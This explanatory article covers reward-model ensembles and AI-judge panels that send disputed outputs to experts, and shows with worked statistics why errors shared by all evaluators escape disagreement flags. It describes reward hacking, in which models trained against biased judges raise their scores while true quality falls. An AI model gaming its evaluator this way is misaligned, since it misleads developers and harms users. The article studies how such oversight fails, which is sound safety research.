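# Shared Errors in Reward-Model Ensembles and AI Judges That Disagreement and Uncertainty Flags Miss

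## Why are experts sent the outputs on which evaluators disagree?

Developers of large language models need scores for far more outputs than people could read, so they leave most of the scoring to other models. A *reward model* is trained on human preferences to give an output a number. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade an output or choose the better of two. Both are *evaluators*. Evaluators make mistakes, and the experts who could catch them, such as doctors or engineers, have time to check only a small share of the outputs. Developers often run several evaluators on every output and show experts only the outputs on which the scores differ. This works if most of the wrongly scored outputs are among the disputed ones.

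### Cheap scores and dear experts

Reward models for deep learning go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human approval, but using human feedback directly as the reward was "prohibitively expensive". They instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a neural network to predict the choices. The network then supplied the reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

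Language-model developers use the same recipe. They take a pretrained model, replace its final layer with one that puts out a single number r, and adjust the whole network until the outputs that people preferred get the higher numbers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

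An AI judge doesn't need this kind of training, only a prompt and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five judges and six clinicians score answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The clinicians cost $9.17 per response, and the most expensive judge cost about 12 cents. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that judging a summary of patient records took an AI judge 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while physicians took about ten minutes. Short verdicts cost even less. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per thousand with GPT-6. At these prices, $10,000 buys roughly 800,000 verdicts from GPT-6 or 1,090 reviews by the clinicians. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but specialists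 can cost much more than these clinicians. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

A flawed score does more harm when developers optimize against it. They do this by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model until its outputs score higher, or by *best-of-n*, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. To induce it, they trained a small model on health questions against a judge whose score included a bonus for answers containing self-praise. The model's score on the benchmark HealthBench fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas the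 same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. A judge's error rate can also rise during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions against a weak judge. Among the rubric points that the judge newly credited, the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

### How disagreement becomes a flag

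If one evaluator has a bias, a second one with different biases may expose it. Several reward models that score the same outputs form an *ensemble*, and several judges form a *panel*.

The members of an ensemble have to differ somehow. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained model many times and gave each copy a new, random final layer. For each copy, they also counted each human comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, which takes far more compute. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, instead assembled a panel of judges from existing models in different families. The panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge at less than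 a seventh of the cost.

Averaging the scores is one use of such a group. The other is to look at their spread. For K evaluators with scores r₁ to r_K and mean r̄, the usual measure is the variance:

s² = (1/K) · Σ (r_k − r̄)²

An output is *flagged* when s² passes some threshold or, if the evaluators vote, when the panel splits. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) prompted one model to moderate online comments from five perspectives, such as free expression and protection from harm, and counted fewer than four matching votes as disagreement. A single judge can also flag an output if it reports a probability for each possible verdict. Li and colleagues treat the largest probability as the judge's confidence, accept the verdict if that confidence is above a threshold, and escalate it if the confidence is below.

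Disputed outputs can also go to another model instead of a person. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case independently, and cases on which their labels differ go to GPT-6 Astra. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses disagreement to drop outputs from training altogether. All of these designs are based on the assumption that outputs on which the evaluators agree need no further review.

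### Query by committee

The idea is older than language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) addressed how a learning program should choose its next question when answers are hard to get. It proposed training several learners on the same data and asking about the input on which they disagree most.

Their simplest example is the game of high-low. A teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. After a few rounds, the secret must lie between the largest number that was too low and the smallest that was too high. Naming a number outside this interval teaches the learner nothing, because the answer would be the same for every remaining candidate. Naming the middle number splits the candidates in half, so the answer gives one bit of information. Ten such questions shrink the interval to 1/1,024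 of its original length, while ten random ones leave about a sixth of it on average.

For most real learning problems, nobody can compute the middle. The committee method approximates it by drawing an even number of learners at random from all those that fit the data, then asking for the label of an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. Where models that fit the same data disagree, the data don't determine the answer, so a new label there adds information.

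Christiano and colleagues applied this reasoning to reward models. They had each member of an ensemble predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. They called the method a "crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

The 1992 argument by Seung and colleagues assumes that the learners can represent the teacher's rule exactly and that the teacher's answers are always correct. The true rule is then always among the surviving guesses, so any answer on which they all agree must be right. Reward models trained on human preferences have no such guarantee, because the labels can be wrong. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of the article. The project's researchers blamed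 labellers under time pressure, who had preferred copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. An ensemble of reward models trained on those labels could all score copying highly and show no disagreement.

### What the spread measures

Researchers usually treat disagreement among evaluators as a measure of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what an evaluator has not learned and which more labels can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes it from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no further information can reduce. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In scoring, aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in human judgment, as when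 half of all readers prefer the shorter of two good summaries.

The standard formula splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members (aleatoric) and the disagreement between them (epistemic). For example, if two reward models each give output A a 50% chance of being preferred to output B, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of A and the other is certain of B, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. If both are 99% sure of A, both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero, whether or not A is the better output.

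Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the spread of an ensemble's predictions can fail even as a measure of missing knowledge. In Young's example, a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the labels in one region of inputs and affects no others. No amount of training data from outside that region reveals the fact, though a single label from inside it would. Well-trained ensemble members all converge on a 50% prediction in that region, so their disagreement vanishes even though the fact is still unknown. A disagreement flag would therefore miss this output, although a low-confidence flag would still catch it. Young also proves that in another training regime, the spread is just leftover noise from the members' random starting points, at a scale that a training setting controls.

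Evaluators can also disagree because they weigh values differently. Two moderators may read a comment the same way and still differ on whether free speech or protection from insult should take priority. There may be no wrong score to correct in such cases, but Wawer and Chudziak argue that experts should see them because someone has to choose between the values.

### The four cases

An evaluator group either agrees or disagrees, and its majority verdict is either right or wrong.

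| | Majority verdict is right | Majority verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators agree** | No review, and no need for one | No review; the error stands |
| **Evaluators disagree** | An expert confirms the verdict | An expert corrects the verdict |

Experts read everything in the bottom row. They don't read the outputs in the top right cell, which look exactly like those in the top left from the outside. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example from each row. In the first, one member of the ensemble gave a good score to an off-topic reply, and the other members pulled the average down. In the second, every member gave a good score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the user.

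Sending experts only the outputs on which evaluators disagree can also miss a whole category of error. One of the eleven criteria in the study by Williams and colleagues was potential for demographic bias. Virtually all the AI judges gave virtually all of some 3,000 responses a perfect mark on it, and the clinicians did not. A disagreement flag would therefore have sent almost none of these marks to a clinician. Across all criteria, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.53 between pairs of judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and 0.22 between judges and clinicians. The clinicians' differences with each other make them an imperfect standard.

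Lowering the disagreement threshold moves some outputs from the top row to the bottom, so experts have more to review. It does not help with an error that every evaluator makes by the same amount, because such an error adds nothing to the spread of their scores. With a single judge, the errors that go unread are the wrong verdicts it gives with high confidence.

### What the expert's label is for

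How useful a flag is depends on how the expert's label is used. The simplest use is correction, where the expert's label replaces a bad score. A review that confirms the score then achieves little, so the best flag is the one that leads experts to the most errors per review.

Other teams want to know how often the evaluator is wrong overall, perhaps to decide whether to use it at all. Disputed outputs are a poor sample for that. If experts read only those and find half of the verdicts wrong, they learn the error rate among disputed outputs but not among the rest. For an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, teams also need expert labels for some undisputed outputs, with each output selected with a known probability.

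Seung and colleagues had in mind retraining the evaluator. For that purpose, a label is useful to the extent that it improves later scores, which it can do without correcting the current one. For example, a label that confirms a narrow majority may considerably improve the members that were in the minority. A label can also correct a score without helping much in training. If people are evenly split over an output, a label on it improves later scores very little, however strongly the ensemble disagreed. Whether selecting outputs by disagreement gives better training labels than selecting them at random has to be tested by experiment.

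### Measuring a flag

When experts review flagged outputs to correct wrong verdicts, the most important measures are precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs whose verdict is wrong, and *recall* is the share of all wrong verdicts that are flagged. Both need to be compared with the results of choosing outputs at random under the same *review budget*, the number of outputs that the experts can check.

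Suppose three judges score ten outputs and the experts can read only four. The judges split two to one on outputs 1 to 4, which are flagged for the experts, and are unanimous on 5 to 10. The majority is wrong on outputs 1, 2 and 5. The flagged outputs contain two of the three errors, so precision is 50% and recall is 67%. Four outputs picked at random would contain 4 × 3/10 = 1.2 errors on average, so the flagged outputs contain about 1.67 times as many.

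Another measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a budget. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a stronger flag than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A perfect flag scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The ten outputs give 21 pairs of one wrong and one right verdict. The wrong verdict has the stronger flag in 10 pairs and the two tie in 9, so the AUROC is (10 + 4.5)/21 = 0.69. Wawer and Chudziak report an AUROC of 0.66 for the split in their panel's votes, but that measures how well the split detects the quarter of comments on which human annotators differed most, not the comments that the panel got wrong.

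Suppose the three judges share a blind spot that makes their unanimous verdicts on outputs 6 and 7 wrong as well. Their votes stay the same, so the same outputs are flagged.

| | Wrong on 1, 2, 5 | Wrong on 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 67% | 40% |
| Errors expected in four random reviews | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Improvement over random review | 1.67 times | none |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 |

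With the blind spot, flagging outputs for expert review is no better than picking them at random. Experts who read only the flagged outputs could not notice this, because in both columns they see four disputed outputs and find two errors. They would have to label some of the undisputed outputs to learn which column applies.

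## Which errors can disagreement never reveal?

All three judges had the same blind spot on outputs 6 and 7, so their votes did not reveal it. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) separate shared errors like this from errors that make evaluators disagree, and prove that the evaluators' scores alone cannot show how large the shared errors are. A similar limit applies to yes/no verdicts.

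### Shared and individual error

Suppose J evaluators score an output whose true quality is q. The score from evaluator j is

r_j = q + c + u_j

The *shared error* c is the same for every evaluator, though it varies from output to output. The *individual error* u_j is specific to evaluator j. If every evaluator overrates long answers by half a point, that half point is part of c. If one of them also overrates answers with bullet points, that extra credit is part of its u_j.

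The derivation assumes that all the evaluators use the same scale, since otherwise the spread of their scores would partly reflect different units. It also assumes that both kinds of error average zero across outputs, and that the individual errors are equally variable and independent of each other and of c.

The mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors, so the error of the mean is c + ū. Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, but the average of J copies of c is still c. Therefore

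variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the mean:

r_j − r̄ = (q + c + u_j) − (q + c + ū) = u_j − ū

Quality and shared error both cancel. The disagreement on an output, s², is the average of (u_j − ū)², which equals the average of u_j² minus ū². The expected value of u_j² is Var(u) and that of ū² is Var(u)/J, so

expected disagreement = (J−1)/J × Var(u)

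Shared error counts in full towards the error of the mean and adds nothing to the disagreement. Here are two panels of four evaluators:

| | Mostly shared error: Var(c) = 0.8, Var(u) = 0.2 | Mostly individual error: Var(c) = 0.2, Var(u) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one evaluator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.15 | 0.60 |

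Individual evaluators are equally accurate in both panels, but the panel that disagrees four times as much has less than half the error variance in its mean score. This is because averaging removes most of the individual error and none of the shared error. Choosing the panel with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the one with the less accurate mean score.

In both columns, the last two rows add up to the first. This follows from a result in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994), which calls the disagreement within an ensemble its "ambiguity". As *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* states the result, an ensemble's error equals its members' average error minus their disagreement. This holds exactly for squared errors on any single output. For example, if the true quality is 5 and two evaluators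 give 6 and 8, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their disagreement is 1, so the squared error of their mean score, 7, is 5 − 1 = 4.

Disagreement measures how much averaging the members' predictions reduces error. Calculating the error that remains also requires knowing the members' average error, which takes labelled data. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore combined disagreement on unlabelled data with cross-validation, which tests each network on labelled examples left out of its training.

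### What a flag can still find

Unlike a comparison of two panels, a flag has to identify the outputs that a single panel scored least accurately, and under the assumptions above it may fail completely. If the individual errors follow a bell curve, their average is independent of their spread, which is a standard result in statistics. Outputs with a wide spread would then have no larger errors in their mean scores than outputs chosen at random, even if there were no shared error.

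Disagreement is a useful flag because real evaluators are more erratic on some outputs than on others. Suppose four evaluators each have an individual error variance of 0.2 on easy outputs and 2 on hard ones.

| | Easy outputs | Hard outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.15 | 1.50 | 10 |
| Error variance of the mean, no shared error | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Error variance of the mean, Var(c) = 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.5 |

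Without shared error, the outputs that disagreement flags for experts have ten times the error variance. Shared error reduces this to about one and a half times, and experts do not see most of the error in the easy outputs.

The table assumes that shared error is equally large on easy and hard outputs. In practice, shared errors might be larger on hard outputs, where the evaluators also tend to disagree, so a disagreement flag would catch some of them. Or the evaluators might all overrate fluent, confident prose, in which case most shared errors would occur where they agree. Which pattern holds for a given panel has to be measured.

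Some disagreement is also harmless. Afrin and Shihab's full formula has another term for how leniently each evaluator scores all the answers to a prompt. If one judge marks every answer to a legal question two points lower than the others, the spread on those answers is large, but their ranking doesn't change. Experts who followed the flags would spend time on scores that were already in the right order.

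Afrin and Shihab object to treating agreement as proof of correctness, but they still think disagreement is useful, for example for finding parts of the scale where evaluators are poorly calibrated.

### Why no other statistic of the scores would do better

It's natural to hope that something cleverer than the spread could detect shared error: perhaps the correlations between evaluators, or a model trained on the full pattern of scores. Afrin and Shihab rule this out with a short proof. Take any amount h, which may differ from output to output as long as it averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from the error of every evaluator:

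r_j = (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j

The two changes cancel, so every score stays exactly as it was.

Suppose four evaluators give a long answer 8, 8, 7 and 9, and a short answer 5, 6, 4 and 5. The mean scores are 8 and 5. These could be the true qualities, with no shared error. But both answers could also deserve 6.5, with a shared error that adds 1.5 points to the long answer's scores and subtracts 1.5 from the short one's. The eight scores are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them alone can show which case is true. Adding a hundred evaluators with the same bias toward length would not change this.

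The same reasoning applies to the agreement statistics that developers often report for their judges. Under the model above, the covariance between two evaluators' scores is Var(q) + Var(c). Two judges may score alike because they both recognize good outputs or because they both like the same bad ones, and the covariance alone can't distinguish these cases.

Afrin and Shihab say the limit can be overcome with a measurement from outside the panel or with extra assumptions about how the scores arise. *CARE* (2026) relies on assumptions. It treats judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, one being true quality and the rest being influences that several judges share, and estimates the factors without labels. It must then identify which factor is quality. If the assumptions hold, this can separate quality from shared error, but the scores alone can't confirm that every assumption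 holds.

### Anchors

An *anchor* is a quality measurement from outside the ensemble, such as an expert's label or the result of a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. If the anchor is perfect, subtracting it from the mean score gives the error c + ū.

Real anchors have errors of their own. If an expert's label is q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ², subtracting it from the mean score leaves c + ū − η. The variance is now

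Var(c) + Var(u)/J + τ²

The same noise, η, is subtracted from every evaluator's score, so the evaluators all appear to share an error of that size, while their disagreement stays the same. An audit that relies on one hurried expert, or on one stronger AI judge, will therefore make a panel look more prone to shared error than it is.

A second anchor with independent noise solves this problem. Subtracting each anchor from the mean score gives two measurements of the same error:

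c + ū − η₁ and c + ū − η₂

The two measurements share c + ū. Since η₁ and η₂ are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, the covariance of the two measurements is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, which does not include τ².

Afrin and Shihab checked this on 200,000 simulated errors from a four-judge panel whose true error variance was 0.625. As they raised the variance of the anchor noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

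Independent anchors are harder to find outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two good measurements of the same quality should correlate positively, so at least one of the models was a poor anchor on the open-ended prompts, which are also the ones whose answers no program can check.

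### When the anchor has the same bias

Experts can share the evaluators' biases, especially if the evaluators learned from labels by similar people. The labellers in the summarization project who preferred copied sentences would have been a poor check on the reward model trained on their choices.

Suppose that an anchor contains a fraction λ of the judges' shared error, so that subtracting it removes that fraction of c. The covariance from the two-anchor method becomes

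(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) × Var(c) + Var(u)/J

For the panel with mostly shared error, the true value is 0.85. If one anchor has all of the judges' bias (λ₁ = 1), the estimate drops to 0.05, even if the other anchor has none of it. Noise in a single anchor makes the estimate of shared error too high, while bias in common with the judges makes it too low.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows how to estimate this contamination with at least two judges and two anchors. The method uses four kinds of covariance:

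- K, between two judges: Var(q) + Var(c)
- M₁, between the judges and anchor 1: Var(q) + λ₁Var(c)
- M₂, between the judges and anchor 2: Var(q) + λ₂Var(c)
- P, between the two anchors: Var(q) + λ₁λ₂Var(c)

These are four equations with four unknowns, and solving them gives

Var(q) = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

The other unknowns can then be calculated. For example, if Var(q) = 1, Var(c) = 0.8, one anchor is clean and the other contains half of the shared error, then the covariances are K = 1.8, M₁ = 1, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1. The formula gives (1.8 − 1.4)/(2.8 − 2.4) = 1, the correct value of Var(q), and subtracting that from K gives Var(c) = 0.8.

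Trusting one anchor can make the estimate for another badly wrong. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the second anchor's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. An estimator that assumed the first anchor's error was uncorrelated with the shared error recovered this value when the assumption held. When the first anchor's correlation reached 0.6, the estimate for the second fell to zero, so the second anchor's error wrongly appeared uncorrelated with the shared error.

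However, the formula is undefined if the judges and both anchors share a bias to the same degree, because both λ's are then 1 and the denominator is zero. If the judges also have a separate bias that the anchors lack, the formula gives an answer, but it counts the shared bias as quality without any warning. If judges and anchors all rate in ordered categories, such as marks from 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough to identify the contamination without further assumptions.

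Sunkavalli's equations also require every pair of judges to have the same covariance, which is easy to check. Both real panels in the study failed this check. One consisted of three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other of six language models from different providers that had judged answers to 499 mathematics and science questions. For the language models, Sunkavalli built artificial anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. Applied despite the failed check, the formula gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 for these correlations, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Sunkavalli says the estimator has not yet been validly applied to a real panel.

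### How many labels a guarantee would take

Afrin and Shihab also tried to use their two-anchor method to derive an upper limit on the panel's error variance that holds with high probability. For each of m prompts, they take two answers and use each anchor separately to compute how much the panel overrates one answer relative to the other. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes any general leniency towards that prompt. To estimate the error variance, they multiply the two differences for each prompt, average the products over all m prompts, and halve the result.

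The guarantee then adds a safety margin for the size of the sample:

margin = C₁ × C₂ × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

C₁ and C₂ are the largest differences possible on their scales, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. Afrin and Shihab tested the limit on school mathematics problems, where one anchor was an exact check of the answer and the other was a reward model from outside the panel. With 80 pairs, C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, the margin was 4 × √(3.69/160) ≈ 0.61, while the median estimate was only 0.017.

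The margin was therefore about 36 times as large as the quantity it was meant to protect. In all 855 combinations of panel, averaging rule and number of candidate answers, the resulting guarantee was valid but no tighter than the limit already set by the range of the scores.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so bringing it down to the size of the estimate takes about 36² ≈ 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000. A program can check that many answers in mathematics, but elsewhere people would have to. Clinicians cost $9.17 per response in the study by Williams and colleagues, and at that rate, reviewing both answers in 100,000 pairs once would cost about $1.8 million. The margin is this large partly because it depends only on the range of the scores and doesn't account for how little they actually varied, so a less cautious method might need fewer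 labels.

### Yes/no verdicts

Many judges only accept or reject, without giving a score. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) analyses the simplest case, in which two evaluators check the same claims. Evaluator 1 accepts a share p₁ of the false claims, and evaluator 2 accepts a share p₂. *False agreement* (FA) is the share of false claims that both accept.

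Let each evaluator's error on a claim be 1 if it wrongly accepts the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two errors is FA − p₁p₂. It also equals the error correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) for a variable that is 1 with probability p. Putting these together gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the rest comes from their correlation. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two evaluators can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts.

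Gorbett and colleagues also define the share of the better evaluator's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing:

share exposed = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose that the evaluators wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.69 (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, so no flag | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the weaker evaluator accepts | 95 | 75 | 50 |
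| Only the better evaluator accepts | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Share of the better evaluator's errors exposed | 90% | 51% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 multiplies false agreement by five and hides half of the better evaluator's errors. At the upper bound, the evaluators still disagree on 50 false claims. An expert who reads those claims will find a mistake every time, but it will always be the weaker evaluator's. The review would therefore correct nothing for a team that had used only the better evaluator.

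The correlation can't go above 0.69 here because one evaluator makes twice as many mistakes as the other, so even complete overlap leaves half of the weaker evaluator's mistakes unmatched. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report each correlation as a share of the maximum that the error rates allow. Without that adjustment, a reader could mistake 0.69 for partial overlap, when in fact the weaker evaluator exposes none of the better one's errors.

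If both evaluators have the same error rate p, the share exposed simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). A pair with a lower correlation can still let more false claims through unflagged if its error rate is higher. Two evaluators with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.2 falsely agree on 2.8% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 72% of each one's errors. Two with 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 falsely agree on 2.6%, although disagreement exposes 48% of each one's errors.

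Unlabelled verdicts don't determine false agreement, just as unlabelled scores don't determine c. Suppose both evaluators accept a statement and reject its opposite. They are both right if the statement is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. A shared mistake is certain without labels only when both evaluators accept a statement and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues use such cases to calculate a lower bound on false agreement.

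### The effective number of votes

Correlated errors also limit what a panel gains from adding members. In the model with shared and individual error, the error correlation between two evaluators is the shared part of their variance:

ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u))

Write σ² for the total error variance of one evaluator. Then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1−ρ)σ², so the mean of k evaluators has an error variance of

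ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/k = σ² × (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

With n independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
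| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for this smaller number to right-or-wrong verdicts and found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

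The formula uses the average correlation and works best when all pairs of evaluators are about equally correlated. To check the formula, Kohli divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which doesn't assume equal correlations, and got nearly the same results. More fundamentally, ρ must measure the correlation between the judges' *errors*. Computing that correlation requires labels, so a team can't work out its effective number of votes from how often its judges disagree.

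### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The effective number of votes describes the precision of an average. It doesn't determine how often the entire panel is wrong together, the rate that matters for a disagreement flag. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more models, no set of pairwise correlations can determine this rate.

Three invented panels show how much can still vary. Each panel has three judges, each wrong on 20% of 1,000 yes/no questions, and the errors of any two judges in a panel have a correlation of exactly zero.

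| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge is wrong | 520 | 512 | 480 |
| One judge is wrong | 360 | 384 | 480 |
| Two judges are wrong | 120 | 96 | 0 |
| All three are wrong | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Questions with a split vote | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 120 | 104 | 40 |
| Share of wrong majorities with a split vote | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The three judges are fully independent only in panel B, but the formula gives every panel three effective votes, and each panel sends 480 questions to experts. Those questions include every wrong majority verdict in panel A but none in panel C, where experts who read all 480 would confirm the majority every time. Panel C also has the fewest wrong verdicts, so readers could easily mistake its perfect record on disputed questions for proof that it needs no further checking.

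Chen gives a simple mechanism for errors like those in panel C. Some small share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest, each model errs independently with probability α. The share on which all m models fail is

π + (1 − π)α^m

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change π. With π = 2% and α = 10%, the error correlation between any two models is only about 0.15, yet five such models all fail on 1 question in 50. If their errors were independent and their individual error rates the same, all five would fail on about 1 question in 44,000.

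Chen found signs of such a common core of failures in real models. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3%. The problems were open-ended, so the models could all be wrong and still give different answers. Judges that give yes/no verdicts always agree when they are all wrong.

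We can at least roughly estimate the rate of unanimous failure by labeling a random sample, without labeling 100,000 pairs. Chen's 17 failures in 330 problems give a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

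## Do separately trained reward models make the same mistakes?

Separately trained reward models often make the same mistakes, even when they use different random seeds or are built on different language models. Eisenstein and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence in 2023, when they trained more than 200 small reward models and compared their errors. Those models are far behind today's, but the experiment separates the effect of varying pretraining from the effect of varying only fine-tuning. Later studies have found shared errors in current reward models and traced some to human preference data and others to the pretrained language models they were built on.

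### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labels, again changing only the seed, to get 25 reward models per task and size.

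The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying to users as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. For the first two, the reward models learned from human choices between two outputs. For the third, they learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted the human choice between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 64 summaries, two reward models from the same pretraining run chose the same one 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

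Models from the same run also overrated each other's choices. A summary drawn at random scored 0.67 on average. The one that a reward model picked out of 64 scored:

- 2.88 from the model that picked it
- 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed
- 2.35 from models with a different pretraining seed

Reward models with the same pretraining seed reproduced 89% of the apparent gain, and models with different pretraining seeds reproduced 76%. Both figures fall below 100% because picking the highest-scoring summary favors summaries that the original reward model overrates. Reward models from one pretraining run start with the same internal representation of text. When they learn from the same labels, they tend to attach reward to the same features, so they repeat much of the error. Models from another run share fewer of these errors and give a lower score. Even the 76% is not all real improvement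 in quality, since it includes any error that all 25 models share.

### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues then let ensembles of five pick the outputs by average score. As a measure of success, they used the win rate against the original language model: the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen output above an ordinary one. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models:

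| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |

On summaries, varying the pretraining seed removed about a third of a single model's losses, while varying only the fine-tuning seed removed about a seventh. Gleave and Irving had already found that their ensemble gave weak uncertainty estimates, and they suspected that its members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model.

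Reinforcement learning is a harder test. It usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's outputs, and a weaker penalty leaves more room for reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants with their smallest reward models and scored the results with the larger reward model. When they halved β from 0.05 to 0.025, the average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds. It fell least, from 1.75 to 1.22, with the most diverse ensemble, which used five pretraining seeds.

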